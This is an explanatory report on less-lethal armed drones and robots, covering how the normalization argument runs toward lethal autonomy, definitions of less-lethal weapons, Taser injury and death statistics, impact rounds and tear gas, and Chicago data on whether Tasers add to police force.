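# Less-lethal autonomous force and the normalization of armed autonomy

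## What less-lethal autonomous force is, and the argument about where it leads

Less-lethal autonomous force is the use of drones and robots armed with weapons meant to stop a person without killing them. People steer some of these machines, while others partly steer themselves. The weapons include Tasers, which fire wired darts and use electric pulses to cause pain and muscle contraction, as well as pepper spray, tear gas and rubber projectiles. Police forces, border agencies and companies have proposed such machines and fielded some of them. Supporters say the machines would replace guns and save lives. Critics say that a public used to machines that spray and shock will more easily accept machines that shoot, and later machines that shoot without a person deciding when.

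Deltona High School in Florida has such drones, which carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel and can be sent through the building by remote pilots, as Roebuck reported in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). Justin Marston, chief executive of the maker, Campus Guardian Angel, told Prieur in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025) that the drones first sound a siren and order the shooter to surrender, then use pepper spray, then hit the shooter at 50 or 60 miles an hour. He compared the impact to a blow from a baseball bat. The pilots work from Austin, Texas.

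That drone would need two separate changes before it could fire a gun unprompted. Somebody would have to replace the pepper gel with a firearm, and somebody would have to let software decide whether to fire.

Some drones can already carry both lethal and less-lethal weapons, and at least one has reportedly chosen its own target. The U.S. Army's *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance* describes an event at Fort Rucker where drones carried rifles, shotguns, fragmentation grenades and the M5, a crowd-control weapon adapted from the Claymore mine to throw rubber balls. According to the trade site Soldier Systems Daily (2026), payloads for the Saber, a small quadcopter from the gunmaker SIG Sauer, include a Taser and guns in three calibers, and the .22 version holds 25 rounds and weighs less than half of what the Saber can lift. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI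 picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn.

So engineering is probably not the main obstacle. Someone with authority would have to want such a machine, pay for it and be legally allowed to use it. People disagree about whether the pepper-spray version makes that more likely.

### What counts as less-lethal

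US agencies do not agree on what "less-lethal" covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, compares seven federal definitions. They differ mainly in whether they are based on the designer's intent or on how the weapon compares with a gun. A Pentagon advisory panel once tried a stricter approach by quantifying the effects.

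The US Department of Defense defines non-lethal weapons by what they are intended to do. *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) applies the term to weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or equipment immediately, while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The directive acknowledges that these weapons do not eliminate the risk of death, and it lets commanders use them alongside lethal weapons to make an operation more effective. The label "non-lethal" therefore applies to the weapon, and the operation may still involve lethal force.

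Dropping intent from the definition of less-lethal weapons causes problems, even though it seems like a soft criterion. The Congressional Research Service cites a surgeon with the International Committee of the Red Cross who pointed out that wounds from certain rifles and fragmentation weapons kill only 20 to 25% of combat casualties. The surgeon asked why those weapons wouldn't also count as less-lethal if survival were all that mattered.

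The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, instead defines a less-lethal weapon as one that, used as designed, is less likely to kill or seriously injure than a police firearm. The definition, which the Congressional Research Service adopts, comes from the Office of Justice Programs' *Study of Deaths Following Electro Muscular Disruption* (2008). It is the most convenient of the definitions for questions about policing, because a firearm is what the weapon is supposed to replace. But it sets a low bar. If police guns kill at anything like the rate the surgeon gave for combat, a device that killed one in ten of the people it hit would qualify. The classification also depends only on the risk when the weapon is used as designed. One crowd-dispersal round has a minimum range of 15 meters, and it still counts as less-lethal when an officer fires it from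 five.

The criteria came from the Human Effects Advisory Panel, a now-disbanded group of academics and industry experts that the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office set up in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon meets them if it incapacitates at least 98% of the people exposed to it, leaves at most 1% unaffected, permanently injures at most 0.5% and kills at most 0.5%.

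The panel's own briefing, *Human Effects Advisory Panel Program* (Kenny, 2000), words the last part differently, as permanent damage to 1% of the population, "of which .5% will die". If that means 0.5% of the whole population, the two versions agree. Read literally, it means 0.5% of the 1%, or one death in 20,000 people, which is a hundred times stricter. The briefing defines a person as incapacitated if they cannot do at least one of several listed things, such as walking, seeing, speaking, using a weapon or driving. The effect should wear off within 30 minutes.

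The rubber-ball Claymore that the Army later hung from a drone was designed to disperse crowds without killing, so it passes the Pentagon's test of intent. It very likely passes the comparison with a firearm too. But Kenny's briefing gives it an 80% chance of hitting, so it would have no effect on roughly one target in five, and the panel's standard allows only one in a hundred. This assumes the standard covers everyone the weapon is fired at. If it covers only the people hit, it is unknown whether the munition passes, because the panel found no validated data on how well any blunt-impact weapon incapacitates. The panel also worried about eye damage and about several balls hitting one person at once.

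For anyone who hopes to replace guns, a weapon's reliability matters as much as its low risk of death, because an officer can leave the gun holstered only if the alternative works. The National Institute of Justice puts the risk of death in Taser-type incidents below 0.25%, which is within the panel's 0.5% limit. But that figure doesn't show whether the Taser meets the panel's other criteria, such as stopping 98% of the people it shocks.

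### Who decides to fire

The other half of the question about the school drone concerns control. It helps to separate four grades:

1. Remotely operated. A person at a distance steers the machine and decides every shot.
2. Autonomous flight with human firing. The machine navigates or follows someone by itself, and a person pulls the trigger.
3. Machine-proposed targets with human approval. Software picks out a target, and a person accepts or rejects it.
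4. Autonomous firing. Once activated, the machine identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. This is what "autonomous weapon system" means.

The school drones are remotely operated, but automated flight is already a commercial goal. Skydio, a major supplier of American police drones, says its development aims at "full automation", though it has also pledged not to put weapons on its drones. A drone armed with a Taser could fly itself while an officer controlled the trigger.

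The clearest examples of machine-proposed targets are military and lethal. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* describes ASGARD, a British Army network in which AI identifies targets, ranks them and suggests weapons for destroying them. The head of the army said it had cut a process of hours or days to seconds or minutes. A person with only a few seconds to approve a target has little time to find a reason to refuse. The Swedish drone that chose what to bomb is an example of autonomous firing.

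Most known less-lethal machines fall in the first two grades, though this is a judgement from known cases, not a count. The "autonomous" in less-lethal autonomous force therefore mostly refers to autonomous flight or to planned capabilities. Two broader terms help distinguish the weapon a machine carries from how it is controlled. Armed autonomy covers autonomous functions in a machine that carries any weapon, including a Taser. Lethal autonomy is the narrower case in which the machine itself selects and engages people with weapons meant to kill.

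### Two bodies of law

The same shot from the same drone can be lawful in policing and unlawful in war, or the reverse, so permission to use an armed drone under one body of law does not carry over to the other. Outside the conduct of hostilities, human rights standards govern force by police and border guards. An officer may use force only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat, and may deliberately kill only to protect life. Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, a soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter without first trying an arrest or a milder weapon. The limits are mostly on who may be a target, how much harm to civilians is excessive and which weapons treaties forbid. Less-lethal weapons therefore have a clear role in policing but often have none in war. Stanford Law School's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* (2016) notes the odd result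 that international law sometimes allows soldiers to kill but not to disable. For example, police may fire tear gas at a rioting crowd, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Fidler (1999), in *The International Legal Implications of “Non-Lethal” Weapons*, warned that non-lethal weapons could add to international law's difficulties in controlling war.

### The argument in four premises

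Complaints about less-lethal weapons are older than armed police drones. Koplow (2015), in *Red-Teaming NLW*, had enough of them to compile a top ten. The newer worry is about normalization, the process by which officials, courts, buyers or the public come to treat a once exceptional practice as ordinary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group known as EFF, objects to the school drones partly because they would help "normalize armed drones as a solution to other policing problems". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

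1. The less-lethal label makes these weapons seem safer than they are.
2. People use such weapons more readily than they would use guns, above all when a machine carries them.
3. Acceptance, technology and legal permission carry over from less-lethal machines to lethal ones.
4. Existing rules do not stop the carry-over.

The conclusion is that less-lethal machines increase the likelihood of lethal machines and, eventually, of lethal autonomy. Showing that armed police robots came after Taser drones does not support this conclusion if the robots would have come anyway.

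The argument also depends more on the carry-over than on the claim about the label. Most of it survives without the label claim, because distance and convenience could make people quick to use these machines even if everyone understood the risks. If the carry-over is wrong, critics can still object that pepper spray and Tasers hurt people, but they have no argument about where using these machines leads.

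A gap between the risk that officers, buyers or the public expect and the risk that the data show would be evidence that the label misleads. Injury figures alone cannot establish this, because users may have known that a weapon would hurt many people. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found something close to this gap in the military, where commanders with non-lethal weapons could not accurately predict the effects. The vocabulary itself is evidence against the premise. According to the Congressional Research Service, most law enforcement agencies prefer "less-lethal" or "less-than-lethal" to "non-lethal" because the weapons can kill, so professionals, at least, have been warned. School boards and parents may not notice the difference between the terms.

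Supporters and critics disagree most directly about whether less-lethal weapons make people readier to use force. Susan LeVine, a policy official in the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office, argues that these weapons have saved the lives of civilians and American troops. Her argument concerns cases where less-lethal force replaced gunfire. Critics point to cases where an officer uses the weapon when milder force or none would have done. The Congressional Research Service notes that officers regularly use less-lethal weapons on crowds and people resisting arrest, in situations where firing a gun may not be justified. This doesn't establish that the weapons add force, because a Taser may replace a baton or a wrestling match rather than a gun. A better test would compare total force and total shootings before and after a department gets the weapons. If shootings fall and other force does not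 rise, that would count against the claim that the weapons make force more likely. Testing the claim about machines would also require comparing the same weapon in an officer's hand and on a drone.

Less-lethal autonomous weapons could lead to lethal ones through shared technology, growing acceptance, and legal permission. The technological link is the easiest to show, because SIG Sauer's Saber can carry either a Taser or a 9mm firearm. Evidence for growing acceptance would be surveys in which people who have got used to pepper-spray drones become more willing to see armed ones, or police departments that buy the first and then ask for the second. Legal permission would carry over if a court or legislature treated approval of a less-lethal machine as a reason to approve a lethal one. Long use of less-lethal machines without any of these steps toward lethal ones would count against the whole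 argument.

The school drone fits the critics' argument poorly. Marston told Prieur that the idea came from fighters in Ukraine, so the technology moved from the battlefield to the school. Armies did not need pepper-spray drones to get lethal ones. The argument is therefore weakest for the military, which already has lethal machines, and strongest for domestic policing, where they are still rare and public resistance might otherwise keep them out.

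EFF complains that company ethics currently do more than legislation to decide whether American police arm their drones, and those ethics can change. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called the idea of such bans "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about the military, not police, but EFF took the remark as a sign that Skydio would not restrict its customers. Rules that name only lethal weapons leave another gap. San Francisco's 2022 policy bars police from using deadly force through robots, which does not cover a Taser, and the treaty talks in Geneva concern lethal autonomous weapon systems. Rules that cover both kinds of weapon, and hold when a department or a vendor asks for an exception, would be evidence on the other side. *Uses and Parameters*, the drone policy of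 Washington, DC's Metropolitan Police Department, meets the first of those conditions because it bans weapons on the department's drones, including less-than-lethal ones.

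## How often Tasers and other less-lethal weapons injure and kill

The critics' first premise is that the less-lethal label makes weapons seem safer than they are. Among these weapons, researchers know most about the dangers of the Taser. Reuters has documented more than 1,000 deaths in the United States after police Taser shocks, while the best-known medical study found a serious injury in about one use in 400. Both figures can be right, since the first is a total count of deaths and the second is a rate of injury per use.

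### How a Taser works

Most of the medical research concerns the X26, a pistol-shaped Taser that went on sale to police in 2003, and its predecessor, the M26. According to a Canadian public inquiry's description, which the Office of Justice Programs reprints, compressed nitrogen fires two hooked darts that stay wired to the weapon and can sink up to 9 millimeters into the skin. The lower dart is angled eight degrees downward, so the darts land about a foot apart for every seven feet they travel. Both must normally hit for the weapon to work. One pull of the trigger starts a five-second cycle of 19 pulses a second. The officer can lengthen the cycle by holding the trigger down, or start another.

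The Taser needs its 50,000 volts to jump the gap between a dart stuck in clothing and the skin underneath. Once current flows through a person, the X26 model's voltage drops to about 1,300, and each pulse lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. J. Patrick Reilly, of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, told the inquiry that the charge in each pulse is a better guide to its effect on the body. Volunteers in Reilly's laboratory found a pulse of 0.5 microcoulombs to the forearm painful and 1 microcoulomb intolerable. A Taser pulse delivers about 100 microcoulombs, and a standard cycle delivers 95 pulses.

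When a Taser's darts land far enough apart, the current spreads into deeper tissue and overrides the brain's signals to the muscles, which contract. The person usually falls and cannot put out a hand. If the officer presses the weapon against someone's body, a technique called drive-stun, the electrodes are too close together to do this, and the shock only causes pain, which does not reliably stop people. In either case, normal strength returns as soon as the cycle ends, so officers have about five seconds to get control of the person before they must decide whether to shock again.

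### How Tasers hurt people

Tasers work by making people lose control of their muscles, which also causes some of the worst injuries. People who can't catch themselves as they fall can break bones or suffer fatal head injuries. A shock is more dangerous on a steep slope or a tall structure, and someone standing in water can drown. Sparks can ignite gasoline or the flammable propellant in pepper spray. The darts mostly leave small puncture wounds, but doctors have treated people with a dart through the eye, throat or skull.

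The effect on the heart is less certain. In pigs, current between darts on either side of the heart can take over its rhythm, and in some animals the abnormal rhythm outlasted the shock and killed them. About a quarter of police Taser shots put darts in the front of the chest, so this could plausibly happen in people, but the human evidence is thin. Doctors recorded ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering in which the heart stops pumping blood, in one teenager who had collapsed two minutes earlier after a shock. A review of people who collapsed within 15 minutes of a shock had heart readings for 56 of them, and only four were in fibrillation. If the shock had directly caused the fibrillation, they would be expected to collapse within a minute, and only one of the four did.

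The other 52 had a heartbeat that was very slow, absent or too weak to produce a pulse. Severe acid build-up in the blood can cause this, and a long struggle produces acid with or without a Taser. But the heart can also reach this state after another fatal rhythm that nobody was there to record. In 2009, the manufacturer advised officers to aim below the chest.

Doctors worry more about long or repeated shocks than about short, single ones. About 93% of exposures in the field last 15 seconds or less, and experiments on volunteers have all used less than 45 seconds. Pigs shocked for more than 80 or 90 seconds in total had more fibrillation and died more often. Most human deaths after Taser use also involved multiple or prolonged shocks. This suggests that longer exposure is more dangerous, but officers shock again when someone keeps fighting, and people who keep fighting are often intoxicated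 or seriously ill. It is therefore hard to tell whether the extra shocks or the person's underlying condition caused the deaths.

Axon, which makes the Taser, lists small children, the elderly, pregnant women, people with impaired hearts and people on drugs or alcohol as at higher risk. Euronews' *Over half US Taser deaths were vulnerable individuals says report* (2018) reports a Reuters finding that more than half of 1,028 people who died belonged to one of these groups, and that nearly a third of the US population does. Laboratory studies can't measure how much higher the risk is, because researchers cannot ethically shock people who are drugged and agitated, and use healthy volunteers instead. Many of these volunteers also received the current through clips on the skin, which typically deliver less energy than darts embedded in it.

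### What the death counts include

Reuters searched for every US case in which someone died after police used a Taser on them and found 1,081 through the end of 2018, according to IOL's *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations*. The Congressional Research Service gives the same total for 1983 to 2017, but those years appear to belong to an earlier, slightly smaller count. Nearly all the deaths came after 2000, when Tasers spread through American policing.

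The count is deliberately broad and includes many cases in which officers also hit, pepper-sprayed or restrained the person. It also includes 17 people who choked on bags of drugs while officers were stunning them, although the pathologists Reuters consulted reached no clear consensus on whether a shock makes choking more likely. Carrier Management (2017), which ran that part of the investigation, describes a death that Reuters left out because the family could not prove that police had used a Taser.

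The count is much lower if it includes only deaths that official rulings linked to the Taser. DNA India's *How Reuters tracked fatalities and Taser incidents* reports that Reuters obtained the cause of death in 712 cases, and that 153 of those rulings, or 21%, listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Most of the 153 rulings listed several causes. Most of the other autopsies pointed to some mixture of heart disease, other illness, drugs and injuries. Taser's manufacturer attributes only 24 deaths to its weapons, all from secondary injuries such as falls or fires rather than from the electricity itself.

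At least 32% of the people in the Reuters count were Black, against 14% of the US population. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Reuters that heavier policing of Black and brown neighborhoods leads to more force, which would produce the same disparity even if a shock were no more dangerous to a Black person than to anyone else.

The Associated Press investigation, conducted with journalism programs at two universities, documented over 1,000 deaths between 2012 and 2021 after state and local police used less-lethal force of any kind, the Congressional Research Service reports. That is around 100 a year. Adding the AP and Reuters totals could count some Taser deaths twice, because the years overlap.

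### Why a death after a shock need not be a death from it

People whom police subdue by force are already more likely than average to die suddenly. Many are intoxicated, mentally ill or living with undiagnosed heart disease, and the struggle itself raises their adrenaline and makes their blood more acidic. Doctors who reviewed the question for the National Institute of Justice noted more than 600 arrest-related deaths in the United States each year, very few of which official records linked to a Taser. Some of the people in the Reuters count would have died in the same struggle even if the officer had not used a Taser.

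A death certificate often doesn't establish whether a Taser caused a death. A medical examiner records a cause of death, meaning whatever began the fatal chain of events, and a manner, such as accident or homicide. "Homicide" here means that another person's actions led to the death and does not imply a crime. The examiner can name the Taser as a cause, list it as a contributing condition, mention it only in the description of how the injury happened, or leave it out.

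Suppose a man with sickle cell trait takes cocaine, becomes agitated, fights with officers and dies. As one option for certifying such a death, the reviewing doctors gave the cause as "cocaine induced delirium resulting in physical subdual" and the manner as homicide. That cause of death does not show whether officers used a Taser.

The doctors often disagreed about how to certify the cases they discussed, and they attributed some of the variation to local custom. They also noted that examiners often rely on a timeline gathered by the same police agency that used the force. Some examiners blame "excited delirium", a label for extreme agitation with overheating and apparent indifference to pain. Critics were already objecting that the term is mostly used for patients who die before anyone can make a specific diagnosis. Such a vague label could easily hide a Taser's contribution. An examiner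 may also wrongly list a Taser merely because it was there, so the true number could be higher or lower than 153.

Comparing death rates before and after police departments adopt Tasers would avoid having to judge whether the weapon caused each death. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, cite one such study, which found that sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as frequent in the year after departments introduced Tasers as before. But the study relied on survey data and did not examine whether Tasers played a part in any of the deaths, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats it with better records.

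### How often a single use causes injury

Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues (2009), in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons*, tracked every Taser use against a suspect at six US police agencies for three years. This is a better design than collecting only bad outcomes because it includes uses followed by little or no injury. Physicians reviewed the police and medical records of all 1,201 people. Three people (0.25%; 95% confidence interval 0.07% to 0.7%) had injuries that the study classified as significant. Two bled inside the skull after falls, and one had a rapid breakdown of muscle tissue.

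Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Nationwide Taser® Study Finds Serious Injuries Rare after Taser Use* (2009) reports that these were real suspects and that records showed almost half had been drinking or were intoxicated. The National Institute of Justice paid for the research. The press release says 492 suspects had mild injuries, but American Medical News' *Serious injuries from Tasers rare* (2009) reports that 938 had none, and together these exceed the 1,201 suspects studied. The 492 figure is probably the number of wounds, since most people are hit by two darts.

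Two of the 1,201 people shocked with Tasers died in custody. One collapsed five minutes after the shock and the other 20 minutes after. One had an enlarged, weakened heart and cocaine in the blood, and the other had taken antipsychotic drugs. Medical examiners ruled that the Taser had not contributed to either death.

The National Institute of Justice's review, finalized in 2011, relied on a panel of pathologists and other doctors who spent three years considering nearly 300 deaths after Taser-type shocks. They studied 22 of the deaths in detail and consulted about 175 research papers. The institute excluded anyone who had worked as a litigation consultant for or against the manufacturers. The panel found no conclusive evidence of a high risk from short shocks in "healthy, normal, nonstressed, nonintoxicated persons", but police seldom need to shock people who fit that description.

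The panel is also the source of the National Institute of Justice's figure of under 0.25%, or one in 400, for the risk of death in a Taser incident. The panel cites a study by Bozeman and colleagues for this figure, and Bozeman sat on the panel, so it is not a second, independent result. In the original study, 0.25% was the rate of significant injury, and 0.17% of people died. Examiners blamed none of those deaths on the Taser, but 1,201 uses without such a death cannot rule out a true risk of about one in 400. The official figure is best understood as an upper limit on the risk of death.

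More recent work has found much higher injury rates. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) used police records of 2,348 incidents at 17 large US agencies between 2015 and 2019. Of the incidents where a Taser was the main weapon, 11% ended with the person injured and in the hospital, or dead. That is more than 40 times the rate of significant injury that Bozeman found.

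Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Bozeman's physicians judged how bad each injury was and whether it needed treatment. Petersen's team relied on police records, and injury rates varied so much between agencies that the researchers suspected inconsistent record-keeping. An emergency room visit for a punctured cheek could count as a hospitalization in one city and not in another. The team also approached only larger agencies with many police shootings, and 26 of the 99 agreed to take part. So 11% is likely too high as an estimate of serious harm from the shock itself, though it may be a fair estimate of how often a Taser arrest ends at a hospital.

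Nielsen and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen pooled 19 studies covering 117,789 incidents. Their results for injuries of any severity appear below, next to Petersen's results for serious outcomes.

| Type of force | Any injury, all studies (Nielsen and colleagues) | Any injury, higher-quality studies (Nielsen and colleagues) | Hospitalized or killed (Petersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
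| Taser | 24.5% | 26.8% | 11% |
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% | 2% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% | 24% (all impact weapons) |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% | 50% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% | not studied |

Individual studies behind these averages put the Taser injury rate anywhere from 0 to 75.6%, partly because only two of the 19 made clear that they did not count dart punctures as injuries. The 95.7% for dogs comes from a single study. Nielsen and colleagues could not calculate a serious injury rate for any weapon, and they call their evidence weak. They also checked for conflicts of interest and found one study with an author whom a Taser manufacturer had paid to write a literature review. Six studies, including Petersen's, had no clear statement either way. The review left out experiments on healthy volunteers, where manufacturer funding was more of a problem.

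Still, the two sources agree that pepper spray injures people less often than a Taser does, and that dogs are much worse than either. Petersen's comparison holds after adjusting for factors such as whether the person resisted or had a weapon. The gap between Tasers and impact weapons mostly disappears after adjustment, with predicted rates of hospitalization or death of 13% for Tasers and 16% for impact weapons.

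### How a small risk produces a large count

VOA's *US Communities Rethinking Taser Use After Deaths* reports that Reuters found at least 49 deaths after Taser shocks in 2018. Calculating the risk per use requires knowing how many people police shocked that year, but federal data on these weapons are scarce, so that number has to be a guess.

Suppose it was 100,000. American police had about 260,000 Tasers in 2010, so this would mean that an officer fires each one at somebody roughly once every two and a half years, which doesn't seem crazy. The risk of dying after a shock is then

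49 ÷ 100,000 = 0.049%, or about one in 2,000.

If the Taser contributed to 21% of those deaths, the share in the rulings that Reuters obtained, then it contributed to about ten deaths a year, or one for every 9,500 uses.

At a rate of one death per 9,500 suspects, we would expect 0.13 deaths due to the Taser among the 1,201 suspects in Bozeman's study. About seven in eight studies of that size would find none, as Bozeman's did. A careful study can therefore find no Taser deaths even if Tasers kill ten people a year across the country, or a couple of hundred over two decades.

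The guess of 100,000 affects both risks, but not enough to change the conclusion. Both would double if police shocked only 50,000 people and halve if they shocked 200,000. For the risk of death after a shock to reach the official ceiling of one in 400, police would have had to use Tasers on fewer than 20,000 people nationwide. About 94% of America's roughly 18,000 police agencies issue Tasers, according to The Fiji Times' *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations*. That would be little more than one use per agency issuing them per year, whereas Bozeman's six agencies together averaged 400 a year.

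Petersen's data allow a rough check. Two people died in the Taser incidents in that sample, or roughly one in 1,000, but two deaths are too few to distinguish this rate from one in 2,000. Reuters may also have missed some deaths.

Serious injuries outnumber deaths. If Bozeman's 0.25% serious-injury rate applied nationally, 100,000 uses a year would seriously injure about 250 people, with a range of 70 to 700 given the study's margin of error.

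### Impact rounds and tear gas

Nobody has a good count of how often police fire less-lethal weapons at crowds, so nobody can do the same calculation for these weapons. In 2017, the physician Rohini Haar and colleagues published systematic reviews of the medical literature on impact projectiles and on chemical irritants. Petersen and colleagues, who cite both reviews, note that such studies show the weapons can maim and kill but usually cannot measure the risk across everyone exposed.

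Haar later co-wrote *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2023), a report by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights that updates the search of medical papers for injuries from impact rounds such as rubber bullets. It found 2,190 injured people in papers from 2016 to 2021. At least 12 of them died and 945 were left with permanent disabilities. Eye injuries, including blindness, made up 65% of the injuries.

The 43% disability rate applies only to people whose injuries were reported in medical journals, which leave out people who go home with a bruise. Metal birdshot caused 82% of the injuries, and its spray of small pellets has little in common with a single rubber or foam round. The groups behind the report campaign for protest rights, with money from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundation and others. That is a reason to check how they interpret the data, but 945 documented disabilities would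 be serious regardless of who counted them.

The report's argument about range is harder to dismiss. At close range, some impact rounds can penetrate skin much as live ammunition does. From far away, the rounds are inaccurate and hit faces or bystanders. If no distance is both safe and close enough to aim accurately, better training won't solve the problem. The report concludes that safe and effective use is doubtful.

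The low injury rate for pepper spray in Petersen's study is not evidence that tear gas is safe, because it comes mostly from officers spraying one person with a handheld can. Tear gas over a crowd drifts onto people nobody meant to target and can linger between buildings. *Lethal in Disguise 2* describes wounds from the canisters as well as damage to lungs, skin and eyes, and some recent research suggests delayed effects that police records would not capture.

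### Does the label mislead?

The term "less-lethal" is accurate for the Taser when compared with guns. The risk of death is roughly one in 2,000, far below that of a gunshot wound, and most of that risk may not be due to the shock. Critics who cite 1,000 deaths without saying how many times police used the weapon make it sound deadlier than it is.

Pepper spray has a better safety record than Tasers in both Petersen's data and Nielsen's, although an Axon executive told Reuters that Tasers are "the safest force option available to law enforcement", as Police1 reports. The company accepts 24 deaths, far fewer than the 153 official rulings that name the Taser. Many police agencies rank Tasers and pepper spray at the same level of force, so an officer choosing between them may not know that Tasers send people to the hospital several times as often.

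The first premise is therefore partly right. The "less-lethal" label covers weapons with very different risks, and it doesn't account for who is hit or how long a shock lasts. It is most misleading for impact rounds and least misleading for a single short Taser shock to a healthy adult. These studies do not measure what officers, school boards or the public expect, so the premise remains plausible but unproven. The label is also a poor guide to the risk of the drones at Deltona High School. Their pepper gel resembles the weapon with the best injury record in the table, but they can also stop a shooter by flying into the person at high speed, which none of these studies examined.

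## Whether less-lethal weapons replace guns or add to the use of force

A Taser that kills one in 2,000 people it is used on could save lives or add deaths, depending on what officers would have done without it. Supporters expect officers to use it where they would have fired a gun, which would save lives. Critics expect them to use it where they would have kept talking, which would add deaths. Both could be right about the same police department. Many uses fall in between, with the Taser replacing a baton or bare hands.

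### Smith's case for replacing the gun

Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive of Axon, made the supporters' case in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. He treats killing by police and soldiers as a technology problem. In his view, police rely on guns because nothing else stops a dangerous person as dependably, so the remedy is a weapon that works better than a gun and doesn't kill. Once such a weapon exists, he writes, "killing becomes unjustifiable". This fits the rules on police force, since a killing isn't necessary if a less harmful weapon would have protected life just as well. Brownfeld (2020), an interview also titled *The End of Killing*, lists Smith's goals, which include policing without killing by 2030.

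"I'm not saying take the guns away," Smith says in Police Magazine's *Q&A* (2019). Smith expects officers to carry both weapons, probably for at least a decade after the less-lethal one catches up with the gun, and to draw the gun less and less.

The argument depends on reliability, and Smith told Brownfeld that Tasers were not yet a suitable substitute for guns. In a laboratory they could incapacitate people as reliably as a gun, but on the street they needed to hold more shots, be more accurate and penetrate thick clothing more reliably. Smith compared them to the Derringer, a pocket pistol with one or two shots. Quartz's *The man behind Taser on police killings, body cams* points out that Smith has a commercial interest in whether Tasers can replace guns.

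The newsroom APM Reports found more than 250 cases between 2015 and 2017 in which American police shot and killed someone after a Taser had proved ineffective, according to WCBE (2019), a public radio station. That was about one in 12 fatal police shootings. Officers do sometimes try the Taser first in encounters that turn deadly, but these cases don't show how often it works, because nobody counts the shootings that a Taser prevented. A failed shot may also make the encounter more dangerous, since the officer has to come close to fire it.

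One widely used Taser cartridge reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer than that to hit reliably, so they often turn to guns when someone is armed. A Taser drone could solve this problem by approaching the armed person while the officer stayed behind cover. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), a report by former members of Axon's ethics board, calls this the most compelling use for such a drone, although most of the board opposed even a trial.

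### A machine has no life to defend

Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot does not need to protect itself when it cannot tell whether someone is a threat. A commander can sacrifice it, so it does not need to shoot before the threat is clear. He adds that a robot need not have anger, panic, or the human tendency under stress to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs.

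Arkin was writing about robots that kill in war, but his point about self-defence may apply better to police, who often shoot because they fear for their own lives. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, noted that officers who believe they are in danger can panic and kill without good reason. It suggested that this may be why a Minnesota officer killed Philando Castile, a motorist, in 2016.

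An operator at a safe distance could wait until an ambiguous situation became clearer. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) says this might buy time for a negotiator, and might let officers use a Taser where they would now need a gun. *Policebots Revisited* (2025) repeats a related point by the philosopher Keith Abney, that police who can send a robot to kill someone can instead send one to subdue the person. Smith's rules for drones, as reported by DroneDJ (2022), would require operators who are not in immediate danger to de-escalate whenever possible and use the least force necessary.

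This is a good argument, but it works only when the officer is the person in danger. A hostage or a schoolchild is still in danger while the machine waits. *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings* (Smith, 2022) uses school shooters to justify Taser drones, but that is the case in which waiting is most dangerous. The argument also doesn't justify letting software decide when to fire, because a remotely operated machine has no life to defend either. And a robot with only a camera and a loudspeaker can wait as long as one with a Taser.

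### Chicago: more Tasers, no visible drop in shootings

How officers use a new weapon depends on the time and risk involved. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) imagine an officer who can talk, use physical force or fire a gun, and who weighs the time each would take and the risks of injury and discipline. The officer may choose a Taser over a gun because it is less likely to kill or to bring a complaint of excessive force, and over physical force because the officer is less likely to get hurt. The officer may also choose it over talking because talking is slow. In 2010, the criminologists Geoffrey Alpert and Roger Dunham called the resulting overuse of Tasers "lazy cop syndrome."

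Ba and Grogger tested this in Chicago, where only sergeants and field training officers had Tasers before March 2010. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. Subtracting the sergeants' change should remove the effect of citywide trends, such as a rise in crime. The data covered 36,112 reported incidents from 2005 to 2015, of which 733 involved firearms.

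| Incidents per 100 officers per month | Jan 2005 to Feb 2010 | Mar 2010 to Aug 2012 | Sep 2012 to Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All force, patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| All force, sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Taser, patrol officers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Taser, sergeants | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Firearm, patrol officers | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Firearm, sergeants | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

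In the first two and a half years, patrol officers' use of force rose by 0.53 incidents and sergeants' by 0.25. The difference, 0.28, is the estimated effect of the Tasers. It is just over 10% of the old rate and on the edge of statistical significance. Taser incidents rose by about 0.52, so roughly half of them added to the force patrol officers already used. Most of the rest replaced force that was about as severe or milder.

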